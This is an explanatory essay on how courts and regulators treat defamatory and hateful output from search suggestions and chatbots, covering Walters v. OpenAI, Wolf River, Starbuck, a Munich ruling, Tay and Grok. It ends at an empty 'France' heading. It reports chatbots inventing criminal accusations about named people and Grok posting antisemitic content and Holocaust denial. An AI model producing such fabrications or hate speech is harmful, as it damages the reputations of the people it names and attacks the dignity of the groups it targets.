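# Meg Leta Jones's "Silencing Bad Bots" and the law of harmful machine speech

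## What the article asks and the law it compares

Meg Leta Jones's *Silencing Bad Bots* (2018), published in *Communication Law and Policy*, compares how legal systems around the world treat false or hateful statements produced by algorithms, including whether the statements are unlawful and, if so, who is legally responsible. When a newspaper prints a false accusation, a reporter wrote it and an editor approved it. But when a search engine suggests the word "fraud" after someone's name, software has assembled the suggestion from what other people typed, so nobody wrote the accusation in the same sense.

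Jones earned a law degree at the University of Illinois in 2008 and later a doctorate in technology, media and society at the University of Colorado, according to the Federalist Society's profile *Meg Leta Jones*. She is now a professor at Georgetown University, where she chairs the Communication, Culture & Technology department. She researches "rules and technological change", according to the university's profile *Meg Jones*.

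### Mean machine communication

Jones uses the term "mean machine communication" for algorithmically produced content that harms the reputation or dignity of a person, an entity or a group. This account relies on the article's abstract, which mentions five kinds of system: search engines, autofill suggestions, personal assistants such as Siri and Alexa, chatbots, and trending lists. Autofill (usually called autocomplete) finishes a search query as the user types it, drawing largely on earlier searches. Trending lists show which topics are attracting attention on a platform. By 2018, chatbots had made headlines for turning "from sweet to spiteful" and trending lists for inaccuracy. The most notorious chatbot of the period was Microsoft's Tay, which users taught to post racist tweets within a day of its release in 2016.

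These systems differ in how far their output can stray from what their makers intended. Sears (2020), in *Algorithmic Speech and Freedom of Expression*, arranged them on a sliding scale. Software that ranks search results or turns match statistics into a sports report does "curated production", applying set criteria to data its operator supplies. An ordinary customer-service chatbot is "interactive" because it responds to outside data. Sears classed autocomplete as "semi-autonomous" because it draws on many people's searches without direct oversight by its programmers and can produce results they never expected. Tay belongs there too, though Sears allowed that the categories overlap. The scale matters because liability often depends on what someone knew or ought to have known, and the people who run a semi-autonomous system may never have seen the harmful sentence.

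Jones's title uses "bots" more broadly than much of the political debate of the time, which was about fake social media accounts. Gorwa and Guilbeault's *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) set out a typology because researchers and legislators lacked a clear shared definition. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* explains that a bot is technically any application that runs automated tasks over the internet. A bot account on social media often transmits the words of a real person. If a campaign worker writes a slogan and a thousand fake accounts post it, the slogan still has a human author, even if that person is hidden. The systems in Jones's abstract, by contrast, produce the content themselves. Their behaviour comes partly from a programmer's intentions and partly from a large volume of inputs, and the Oxford Internet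 Institute's *Botifesto* attributes the difficulty of assigning responsibility to this mixture.

Jones describes what these systems generate as "seemingly objective information". That appearance can make a falsehood more damaging. A reader can attribute an accusation in an anonymous comment to a grudge, but the same accusation in a search box seems to come from nobody, and an employer or prospective landlord may see it while looking the person up. The neutrality is partly an illusion, though. Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk, whom Sears quotes, argued in 2012 that search algorithms incorporate their engineers' judgments about what users will find responsive. They were defending search engines by arguing that results are the company's own speech, but a company that takes this position has a weaker claim that it merely passes on what others wrote.

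### Defamation

Defamation is a false statement, communicated to someone else, that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or organisation. It is called libel when written and slander when spoken. In the United States the details vary by state within constitutional limits, as the Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation* notes, and a true statement cannot be defamatory. Legal Momentum's *A Guide to Defamation for Survivors of Sexual Assault or Harassment* lists five things that a claimant generally has to prove, each of which is a little hard to apply to a machine.

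Defamation requires a false statement of fact. A chatbot's false claim that a named accountant went to prison for embezzlement easily meets that requirement. It is harder to say whether a two-word autocomplete suggestion does, and French and German courts have disagreed about whether such suggestions express anything at all.

The statement must also be about the claimant. Readers can understand it that way even if nobody at the company had the claimant in mind, and with a search suggestion, the user has usually typed the claimant's name already.

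In libel law, "publication" means that someone other than the claimant received the statement. If a woman asks a chatbot about herself and it invents a criminal conviction, she has no claim based on that conversation alone, but the company may have published a libel if her colleague asks the same question and gets the same answer.

For harm to reputation, courts let people sue over some accusations without proving a particular loss, but require such proof for others. The Michigan Supreme Court restated this distinction in 2005 in *Mitan v. Campbell*, according to Revision Legal's *Elements of Defamation*.

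The last element is fault, meaning the defendant's carelessness or knowledge. In Michigan, the claimant must prove at least negligence. In English law, the claimant does not have to prove fault, and the publisher must establish a defence. A claim over the same chatbot output could therefore fail in Detroit, for lack of evidence about how the company tested its product, but succeed in London.

In defamation law, a publisher is anyone legally responsible for communicating a statement, whether or not they wrote it. The Student Press Law Center's *Four elements of libel law* (2001) warns that a newspaper can be sued for reprinting a libellous quotation or reader's letter. Jones's second question therefore still applies when no human composed the words, because a claimant does not have to find an author and may only need to show that a company put the words in front of a reader.

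Fault is a bigger obstacle, above all for public figures. In the United States they must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with spite. Grimmelmann's *AI and Defamation*, a set of readings, points to two sceptical answers to the question of whose knowledge counts when a language model generates the statement. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions, in which case looking for malice inside the model is a mistake. Dan Burk argues that the output is not meaningful enough to defame anyone. Burk's position is hard to reconcile with how people use these systems, since a reader who believes an invented criminal conviction will act on it whether or not the output counts as meaningful in theory. The point about intentions seems sounder,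 but it still leaves open a case based on the people who built and ran the system and what they did once they had learned of the error. A claimant is therefore much better placed after writing to the company and getting no correction.

### Section 230

American claimants face a further barrier, unrelated to fault. Section 230, enacted in 1996, shields online services from liability for content supplied by someone else. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, recounts that before then even a service such as CompuServe, which did not moderate its users' posts, risked liability for anything that someone had complained about. The safe course was to delete whatever drew a complaint. Congress responded by barring anyone from treating a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from another content provider, as set out in the Wyoming Legislature's copy of *47 USCS § 230*. The rule removes the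 status on which a defamation claim depends.

The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. In a case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the company had contributed by designing a search system to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children, but not by providing an open box in which users described the flatmate they wanted, even when they wrote something discriminatory. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man sued because a Google result for his name wrongly suggested he was involved in a child indecency case. He lost because Google had only trimmed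 spaces and changed fonts in text that came from elsewhere.

Courts have placed search results on the protected side of that line, and two trial courts have done the same for autocomplete. Chatbots are more difficult because a hallucination, a false statement that a language model generates as if it were fact, may appear nowhere in the training data, which makes it hard to name another person who supplied it. Defenders of immunity reply that a model only predicts likely words from other people's text, in answer to a user's prompt. That describes the mechanism fairly well, but the statute gives immunity only if someone else made the false statement, and the reply does not identify anyone who did. The argument is stronger where a chatbot summarises a web page that contains the falsehood. The Congressional Research Service therefore expected outcomes to differ between products, and even between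 uses of the same product.

By October 2025 no court had settled whether Section 230 protects AI-generated content. Fortune (2025) quoted a commentator who thought it "almost certainly" does not, and who noted that the chatbot company Character.AI had not even raised Section 230 in a lawsuit over its product. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit weakened the protection for everyone by holding that Section 230 is a defence against liability and gives no immunity from being sued. A company that loses on Section 230 at the start of a case therefore cannot appeal immediately. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) reported that more than 3,000 suits against social media companies could go ahead as a result. Its author, Mike Masnick, is a committed defender of the statute and thinks the ruling is badly wrong, but whether or not he is right,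 years of litigation cost money even when the defendant wins.

Where Section 230 does not apply, the claimant still has to prove every element of defamation. European Union law also protects companies that host other people's content, but a host loses that protection if it knows of illegal material and does not promptly remove it. Section 230 has no such condition.

### Hate speech and the two traditions of free expression

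Hate speech is expression that attacks people for a trait such as religion or ethnicity. Jones's phrase "reputation or dignity" covers both bodies of law she compares, since defamation law protects reputation and hate speech laws largely protect dignity and the standing of groups. If a chatbot called the followers of a religion vermin, a defamation claim would fail both because the chatbot named no one and because it asserted nothing a court could test as true or false. In many countries, a person who said the same thing could be committing a crime, which the state would prosecute without any individual having to show a damaged reputation.

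The American constitution allows unusually few restrictions on speech. *The Medium is the Menace*, on the academic blog Sounding Out!, contrasts them with the stricter laws of countries such as Germany and France. The First Amendment strongly protects most expression, and the Supreme Court has recognized narrow categories of exceptions, including obscenity, defamation and fraud, as *Navigating the Speech Rights of Autonomous Robots* (2021) explains. Hate speech is not one of these categories, so an American prosecutor needs something more, such as a true threat or incitement to imminent violence.

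International human rights law and the European systems close to it balance freedom of expression against other interests. Under the three-part test Sears sets out, a restriction on expression must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary to achieve it. Protecting other people's rights and reputations is a legitimate aim, so a court can weigh a speaker's freedom against the injury in the particular case. American law differs, but its defamation law is also a compromise between reputation and free debate, which judges set for public figures through the actual malice rule. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that much chatbot output deserves First Amendment protection but that the law may still punish demonstrably false statements. Jones later addressed the separate question of whether machine output counts as speech in *Constructing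 AI Speech* (2024), written with the law professor Margot Kaminski.

Nearly every legal system gives some remedy for a false and damaging accusation against a named person, though countries disagree about fault, defences and who counts as the publisher. With speech that expresses hatred against a group, they disagree about whether the words are unlawful at all, which has to be settled before asking who is responsible for them.

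Jones concludes that the outstanding issues need international and interdisciplinary attention. International attention is needed because a handful of American firms run services that people use under dozens of legal systems. The Kofi Annan Foundation (2019) observed that countries with different speech traditions see such firms as a threat to their sovereignty. Wihbey (2026), in *Governing Babel*, finds that nearly every society faces the same questions about who sets the rules and where the lines fall. A company ordered to suppress a suggestion in one country can do so only there, which leaves the harm in place everywhere else, or worldwide, which imposes one country's law on users who never voted for it.

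The Congressional Research Service expects courts to look closely at how a product generates its output and which aspect of that output is illegal. A judge cannot learn this from precedent, but other disciplines can help. An engineer can trace whether a suggestion came from past searches or from a rule the company wrote, and a communication researcher can test whether people who see a name beside the word "fraud" take it as an accusation or as a record of what others have searched for.

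## False accusations by search suggestions and chatbots

Suppose Martin Weber sells cookware online, and anyone who types his name into a search engine sees the suggestion "martin weber fraud". He has never cheated a customer. He can easily show that other people saw the words, and a customer who cancels an order because of them is evidence of harm. The name is common, so the search company might reply that the suggestion concerns some other Martin Weber, but people who know the shop will think of him. The remaining elements of defamation are harder to prove. Courts disagree about whether such a suggestion is a statement at all, whether the search company publishes it, and whether the company is at fault before anyone complains. Karapapa and Borghi (2015), in *Search engine liability for autocomplete suggestions*, counted more than 25 cases about autocomplete in over ten jurisdictions and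 found no consistent trend.

### Whether a suggestion states anything

Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case very similar to Weber's on 14 May 2013 (VI ZR 269/12). A businessman who sold food supplements and cosmetics online found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "fraud". He said that he had no connection with Scientology and had never been investigated for fraud. The appeal court in Cologne rejected his claim because it found no comprehensible meaning in the combination of his name with these words. The Federal Court disagreed, reasoning that because the program draws on earlier searches, users expect the words it puts together to have a real connection.

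Five weeks later, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, reached the opposite conclusion. An insurance company, Lyonnaise de garantie, had sued because "escroc" (swindler) was the third suggestion for its name. The court held that the list had no meaning of its own and was only a tool for finding pages that might contain the keywords, so it was not a statement that could defame anyone.

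The French view fits many suggestions. Nobody who sees "martin weber divorce" can be sure that he is divorced, and people often add "fraud" to a seller's name because they want to check before buying. But on this view the list only records what people wanted to know, and a Paris court had already noticed that suggestions create some of that curiosity themselves. Curious users click on a scandalous suggestion, which makes the search more popular and keeps the suggestion on the list.

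Whether a search suggestion amounts to an accusation can depend on whose name it appears beside, as a 2013 ruling from Milan shows. According to Karapapa and Borghi, the court found that "sect" and "brainwashing" beside a man's name conveyed no definite idea, since he might be a member, a victim or a critic, but that beside a foundation's name they meant the foundation was a sect. "Fraud" beside an online seller's name seems closer to the foundation's case.

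Australia's High Court took a similarly practical view in *Trkulja v Google* (2018). Michael Trkulja, a music promoter who had been attacked in a Melbourne restaurant, complained that Google's results and suggestions associated him with the city's criminal underworld. A lower court had stopped the case as hopeless. The High Court unanimously revived it, holding that an ordinary user could understand at least some of the material as linking him to crime, but did not decide whether Google had defamed him.

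No American court has settled whether a company is liable for false accusations in its search suggestions. Guy Hingston, a doctor, sued Google in California because its search suggestions added "bankrupt" to his name, but he withdrew the claim before the judge ruled.

### Whether the company publishes it

Google usually answered these claims by saying that an algorithm had repeated what other users typed, with no human involved. The Tribunal of Milan rejected this defense on 24 March 2011, in a case about a man whose name appeared with "truffa" (fraud) and "truffatore" (fraudster). The court accepted that Google stored its users' searches, an activity covered by the European protection for hosts, but found that Google's own software had linked his name to the accusation. It ordered Google to remove the suggestion.

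In Hong Kong the same argument failed at an early stage. Albert Yeung, a businessman who manages film and music stars, sued Google because its search suggestions linked him to triads, the local organised crime groups. To get the court's permission to serve the claim on an American company, he had to show a good arguable case. On 5 August 2014 Justice Marlene Ng ruled that he had one. In her view, a publisher need not know that the words are defamatory, as long as it intentionally helps to convey them. She noted that Google recombined data from searches and web pages, removed some material for legal reasons, and had made 516 improvements to its search in a single year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was a passive conduit. The ruling allowed Yeung to pursue his claim for an injunction, but left the question of liability to be decided at trial.

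Justice Ng did not say what kind of publisher Google was. Cheung explains in *Defaming by Suggestion* why this matters. Under the traditional common law, a primary publisher, such as a newspaper, cannot defend itself by saying it was unaware of the libel, but a secondary publisher, such as a newsagent, can if it was not careless. If Google were a primary publisher of every suggestion, it might have to switch suggestions off. But it does not fit the secondary category either, because its system generates the suggestions, whereas a newsagent does not write the magazines it sells.

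English law was more favourable to search engines. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), Google had displayed a web forum extract that linked a distance learning provider to the word "scam". Justice Eady held that Google was not a publisher, even after a complaint, because publication required some awareness of the words and the search ran automatically. Cheung admires him for considering how search worked, but argues that he underestimated how much control Google had.

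The Australian High Court also ruled for Google in *Google v Defteros* (2022), by five judges to two. A Melbourne lawyer had sued over a newspaper article that appeared in search results, and the majority held that Google did not publish the article merely by linking to it. The ruling helps search engines a great deal with ordinary results, but not much with Weber's suggestion, because the words "martin weber fraud" may appear together only in the search box and not in anything another publisher put online.

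### What a complaint changes

Even a court that treats suggestions as the company's own content may hesitate to hold the company liable for all of them. The German court treated Google's suggestions this way, but said that Google did not have to check them in advance. Google's duty arose once it learned of a particular infringement. The court took into account that autocomplete is a legitimate business and that the bad combinations depend partly on what users type. It sent the case back to Cologne for the judges to decide whether the businessman should receive money.

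In an earlier Australian case that Trkulja brought against Google, liability also depended on whether he had complained, though under different law. In 2012 a jury in Victoria found that Google had published defamatory search results about him but had a defence for the period before he complained. He received 200,000 Australian dollars.

Cheung supports liability after notice for autocomplete, which seems a sensible compromise for this technology because Weber can identify the exact words and an engineer can block them. But Weber gets no compensation for the customers who left before he knew why, and a company that receives thousands of letters, some from real fraudsters, has a reason to delete suggestions before investigating the complaints.

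### When the system composes the accusation

A dispute in Munich shows how easily a search suggestion can lead to a full accusation. When someone entered the name of the online bookshop Verlagshaus24, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, anyone who accepted the suggestion could see an AI Overview, the summary that Google's language model writes above the links. It began with "Yes", stated that the shop was known for dubious practices, described its supposed subscription traps and advised customers what to do. The model had mixed up the publisher with other companies. One source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

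Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), issued on 28 May, treats the overview as Google's own statement. Google argued that it only passed on other people's content, but the judges answered that the overview organised the material in its own words and, above all, contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. They distinguished the 2013 autocomplete ruling because that case concerned a search term, while the overview gave the user an answer. Google therefore could not rely on the protection for hosts or the more lenient rule for search engines.

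The court issued an interim injunction that was not limited to Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It required Google to prove the most damaging factual claims, such as the claim that the shop demanded payment twice, and did not accept anonymous customer reviews as sufficient proof. The publisher had not disproved a less damaging claim, that it worked with a particular debt collector, and the court refused to ban that claim.

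*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual. The publisher could win so quickly partly because it sought an injunction. A German injunction is meant to prevent repetition, so the claimant does not have to prove fault. The American claimants below seek damages, and their cases often depend entirely on proving fault.

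#### Walters v. OpenAI

The first American case against an AI developer over a hallucination ended in a Georgia state court in May 2025. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. According to the ABA Journal, the chatbot first answered that it could not open his link. After further queries, it produced a summary saying that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate, of embezzlement. The lawsuit made no such accusation. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and he never published it.

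Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds. The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasoning that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, would not have taken the summary as "actual facts" without checking.

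The judge also found that Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI. Walters argued that OpenAI had acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The judge held that this general knowledge was not enough, because nobody at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. She found that Walters had not met the lower standard of negligence either.

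Finally, Walters had no basis for damages. He conceded that he had lost nothing, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can seek punitive damages.

The ruling on fault could affect many later cases, but the ruling on meaning is narrower than it looks. It depends on a single reader, Riehl, who was sceptical and already had reason to doubt the answer, unlike most people who look up a tradesman.

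#### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, can point to readers who acted on a false claim. Former clients told the company that they had cancelled after reading on Google that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the state had never sued the company. When executives typed the company's name into the search box, autocomplete also suggested mentions of the settlement, so it repeated the same falsehood as the language model.

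Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. It says that Google's AI Overview cited several sources, none of which contained the accusation. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the lawsuit described in the Overview did not exist. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested those totals, but a named contract and a customer who gave a reason for leaving are much better evidence than Walters had. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because of this evidence and because the company does not appear to be a public figure. It may therefore need to prove only negligence.

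In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court, without ruling on the merits, because Google had missed the thirty-day deadline for moving it. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is another claimant with a tangible loss. He sued Google after an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender and, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), a concert was cancelled.

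#### Starbuck v. Google

The American activist Robby Starbuck is, for now, treated as a public figure in his case against Google, so he must prove actual malice. He argues that Google knew of the problem because he told it. In 2023 he complained publicly that Google's chatbot Bard had tied him to a white supremacist, and he exchanged emails with an employee about it. He wrote to Google's legal department in July and August 2025. His claim covers 22 later outputs, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record.

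On 24 July 2026 a Delaware court refused to dismiss Starbuck's claim against Google. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, notes that Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice by the individuals responsible for the output, not merely by Google as an organisation. The letters might help him do so if they identified the same falsehoods and reached staff who could have acted. The judge had not seen the letters, but under Delaware law a claim survives at this stage if the claimant could possibly succeed.

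Starbuck also makes a weaker argument based on statements he says the chatbot generated, which were that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage him and that it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge allowed both allegations to stand for now. A chatbot that makes up criminal convictions can also make up a confession, so he will need Google's internal records to support the allegations.

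### Disclaimers, prompts and Section 230

OpenAI's terms warn users that output may be inaccurate and that they must evaluate it themselves. AEI, an American think tank, argues that *Walters* rewards companies for being open about such problems. That openness is useful, but a warning attached to every answer does not help readers tell which one is false. Munich Regional Court I was unpersuaded by warnings because it likened an overview that makes sense by itself to a magazine headline. A magazine can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the cover. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. In Delaware, Google's disclaimers may still matter, but the court wants evidence of what users saw.

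A company can also blame the person who typed the prompt. This is a fair defence when someone coaxes a chatbot into an accusation in order to sue over it, and Google says that Starbuck's supposed confessions came from manipulative prompts. The defence is less convincing when a customer asks an ordinary question. In Munich, Google itself suggested the incriminating word. Riehl's case falls between these. He pressed on after the chatbot said it could not read the document, but he did not ask it to invent a crime.

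Whether Section 230 protects a company depends on where the falsehood came from. Karapapa and Borghi thought that it could protect an American search engine as long as a suggestion reflected what the search results contained. Hingston had a plausible answer to that defense, since he said that the results had nothing to do with his being bankrupt. Wolf River's allegation about the cited sources matters for the same reason, because if it is true, Google cannot attribute the falsehood to another author. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, take the firmer view that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content at all. Google did not include Section 230 among its three grounds for dismissal in Delaware.

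There is also a practical argument against immunity, which the Munich judges made about the European rules. The publisher could not have sued the owners of the linked pages, because they had never accused it of anything, so nobody would be responsible if Google were not.

### Liability after notice or for careless design

Notifying the company works less well for a language model than for autocomplete. An engineer can block the suggestion "martin weber fraud", but a language model can make the same accusation in countless other ways. Eight days after the Munich publisher complained, a search still produced an overview with similar main points. The original text had gone by the time of the hearing, and Google argued that the danger had passed. The court replied that nobody could rule out its return. An American public figure faces a greater difficulty, because a letter about an invented assault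 shows that Google knew that accusation was false, but not necessarily that it knew about an invented shooting two months later.

The alternative is to ask whether the company built and tested the system carefully. This could compensate someone for harm that occurred before any complaint, and it gives developers a reason to prevent errors that no victim has yet discovered. In *Walters*, the plaintiff's lawyer argued that a prudent company would not have released a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for operating ChatGPT at all, however careful it had been, and Walters had not identified a precaution that OpenAI should have taken but didn't.

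Wolf River may be able to identify such a precaution. If an overview cites five pages and none mentions a lawsuit, checking the text against those pages could have caught the error. Munich Regional Court I thought that Google was capable of making this comparison. Engineers would have to testify about how reliably an automated check would work and what it would cost. The precaution is less useful for a chatbot that answers from its training alone, because there are no sources to compare.

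A claimant might instead argue that the chatbot is a defective product and that a safer design was available. The trial would then focus more on the system and its testing than on what anyone knew about one sentence. But American product liability law mostly covers bodily injury and property damage. The Supreme Court has also barred defamation liability without fault since 1974, at least when the speech concerns public matters, and judges may not let a claimant avoid that limit by relabeling the claim. Public figures would gain little from a negligence claim, because carelessness falls short of the actual malice they must prove.

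The Munich court considered a rule between the two. It was willing to assume that Google must review an overview only after someone complains, but it would not limit that review to violations that are obvious at first glance, as the law does for ordinary search results. A search engine cannot easily check whether a stranger's web page is true, but it can compare its own summary with the underlying pages. Google had not done so even after the publisher wrote to it. Google told Xpert.Digital, for *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), that the case concerned narrow errors and that it planned to appeal.

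## Chatbots that produce hate speech

Mark Walters and Wolf River Electric could sue because a language model had made a false statement about them by name. A chatbot that praises Hitler may injure millions of people without giving any of them grounds for such a suit, so the response usually depends on the company, a prosecutor or a regulator. Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and xAI's Grok in 2025 both posted hate speech publicly on Twitter (now X). Tay picked up its racism from users, while Grok's worst week of hate speech came just after xAI had changed its instructions.

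### Tay

Microsoft released Tay in March 2016 as an experiment. The chatbot learned from its conversations with Twitter users, and the company shut it down after one day because of its obscene and inflammatory tweets, according to Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016). One of the tweets was "I hate jews".

Unlike a chatbot with fixed replies, Tay changed its replies based on what people wrote to it, so users who sent it racist messages could affect what everyone else saw. In a LawTech.Asia essay that discusses Tay, the law student Loh points out that chatbots of this type usually run without a human operator checking their output. Some users corrupted Tay deliberately, but a chatbot can also learn abusive language without anyone intending it, because developers train these systems on large volumes of online conversation that they cannot easily filter. A few years after Tay, the developers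 of the South Korean chatbot Luda Lee also withdrew it after it said it would "rather die" than live with a disability.

### Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Grok into X, where it replies publicly to users who mention it. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. An update that weekend told the chatbot not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk's Grok chatbot* (2025). Within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", praising Hitler and endorsing violence against Jews. A letter to Musk published by the US Senate (2025) described how it had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

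Musk first said that users had manipulated Grok, which had been "too compliant to user prompts" (Browning 2026, *Libel by Chatbot?*). xAI later apologized and blamed changes to the code (Mezha, *EU demands explanation from xAI over praising Hitler*). Both explanations may be true, since some of the offensive replies did follow provocative prompts. But users provoke chatbots all the time, and the software had changed that week, so xAI's account explains the timing better than Musk's.

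xAI deleted posts and for a while Grok replied only with images. The company also said that it now blocked hate speech "before Grok posts", Polskie Radio reported. In its apology it called the episode "horrific behavior" and said it had "refactored the entire system". Four months later, Grok nevertheless posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection", a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The post had a million views and was still online when Paris prosecutors took it up, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. Grok later posted a correction and said that the original had been deleted, DW reported.

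### Whose intent counts

Many hate speech offences require intent. In 2015 an English court convicted a group of Sikh men over threatening posts about Muslims in a Facebook thread that forty people had joined. According to Brown's *The Internet of Hate*, the court found that the men had published the material intending to stir up religious hatred. A court can often infer intent from the words because the defendant chose them.

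Nobody chose Grok's words in that sense. A post about Jews depends on the people whose writing xAI used for training, the engineers who wrote the instructions and the user who typed the prompt. The user may have wanted a racist answer without composing it. The engineers instructed the chatbot to be "politically incorrect", but that doesn't mean they wanted it to praise Hitler. Prosecuting the chatbot wouldn't help either, because a bot has no legal personality and punishment does not deter it. Loh recalls that Swiss police did once seize an art project's shopping bot, along with the Ecstasy it had bought online.

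Singapore is a useful test because it has strict laws against racial and religious hatred, which Loh examined as they stood in about early 2022. Section 298A of the Penal Code sets a prison term of up to three years for knowingly promoting enmity between racial or religious groups. If Tay had posted "I hate jews" in Singapore, a prosecutor would have had to find a person who knowingly promoted enmity. Microsoft's engineers could have answered that they had only built a program to imitate conversation.

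Section 8 of Singapore's law on online falsehoods makes it an offence to create or alter a bot in order to spread a false factual claim. Because the offence is making or altering the bot, a prosecutor does not have to connect anyone to a particular tweet. But section 8 probably does not cover "I hate jews", which is an opinion, and it also requires intention. It might catch users who deliberately corrupt a chatbot, if a court accepted that they had "altered" it. Loh would not punish ordinary users, who cannot foresee how their conversations will affect the chatbot's later replies.

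A section of Singapore's harassment law comes closer. It covers abusive communications "by any means" that are likely to distress someone who sees them, and it does not require intent. However, no court there had applied it to a chatbot's developer.

Courts could also stretch the meaning of intention. In one of Michael Trkulja's cases against Google, an Australian court reasoned that the company intended to publish everything its automated systems produced. Loh is wary of extending this reasoning from defamation to criminal law, since it would make developers liable however careful they had been. The objection is sound when the penalty is prison rather than damages.

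Loh prefers to punish negligence and offers a redraft of section 298A that covers anyone who negligently promotes hatred "by means of a bot". But the redraft keeps the section's closing words, which require an act that the person "knows is prejudicial" to harmony between the groups. A careless developer without that knowledge would still escape liability unless those words also changed.

A working negligence offence would probably treat Grok more severely than Tay. In 2016 Microsoft could say that it had little experience of how the public would treat a chatbot that learned from its users. By 2025 developers knew about Tay, and xAI had itself loosened Grok's instructions. A court would want to know who had tested the change. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). The drawback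 of such an offence is that nobody yet knows exactly what a careful developer must do. Loh also warns that heavy legal duties could leave the market to the few companies that can afford to comply.

### Unlawful in Paris, protected in Ohio

France makes it a crime to contest crimes against humanity, so prosecutors there took up Grok's post about Auschwitz. In the United States, Holocaust denial falls into none of the exceptions to free speech protection that would let a prosecutor act. If the First Amendment covers chatbot output at all, it would very probably protect that post. Grok's endorsements of violence are closer to unprotected speech, but approving of violence in general is usually lawful under US law. Members of Congress sent Musk a letter, which could embarrass xAI but not penalise it, calling the company's failure to prevent the July posts "reckless, unacceptable, and antisemitic".

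xAI may still delete posts that American law protects, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private companies. Brown separates the legal concept of hate speech, on which criminal laws depend, from the ordinary one found in social norms and platforms' policies. When xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech", it was using the ordinary concept, and it could draw the line wherever it liked.

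That line is harder to draw for a service offered everywhere. A public reply on X can reach readers in Paris, Ankara and Ohio at once. X can hide a post in one country, but only after it has been posted. A filter applied before posting has to use one standard for all these readers, unless the company is willing to show them different replies. Applying the strictest country's rule worldwide would block Holocaust denial everywhere, which may be appealing, but it would also prevent a user in Ohio from getting a rude joke about the president of Turkey.

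### What companies and governments did

Microsoft withdrew Tay quickly and in every country at once, and users lost little because the chatbot was an experiment. Loh suggests that companies may act this way to protect their brands, without much help from the law, though perhaps only after the damage is done. That motive is weaker when provocation is part of the product's appeal. Vergnolle, writing mainly about sexualised images that Grok made in late 2025 and early 2026, argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value".

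xAI kept Grok running and relied on deletion and filtering. These measures can also take effect worldwide within hours, but filters make mistakes in both directions. The Auschwitz post got through, while a filter strict enough to stop it might also refuse to help a pupil who asks what Holocaust deniers claim and why they are wrong. Automated filters are poor at recognising this kind of context, as Loh notes, and users may never learn which lawful answers they have lost.

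#### Turkey

On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court, the 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace in Ankara, ordered about 50 Grok posts blocked, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). The authorities relied on laws against insulting President Erdogan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, which carry sentences of up to four years in prison, and the court cited public order. X removed some of the posts and hid others within Turkey, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*.

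In September a court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account under Article 8/A of Law 5651, which allows restrictions for national security and public order. X had not carried out the order when it was reported, and Turkish users could still open the account.

National blocking leaves the material visible abroad, and many people in Turkey use virtual private networks to get around it. It also endangers lawful expression more than any of the other responses do. Insulting a president is mostly political speech, not an attack on a group for its religion or ethnicity, and critics quoted in Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) say that the authorities often use the law to stifle dissent. Judges are also rarely involved. Of the about 310,000 web addresses that Turkey blocked in 2024, only 938 were blocked by court ruling, according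 to Nazli (2025) in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*.

#### France

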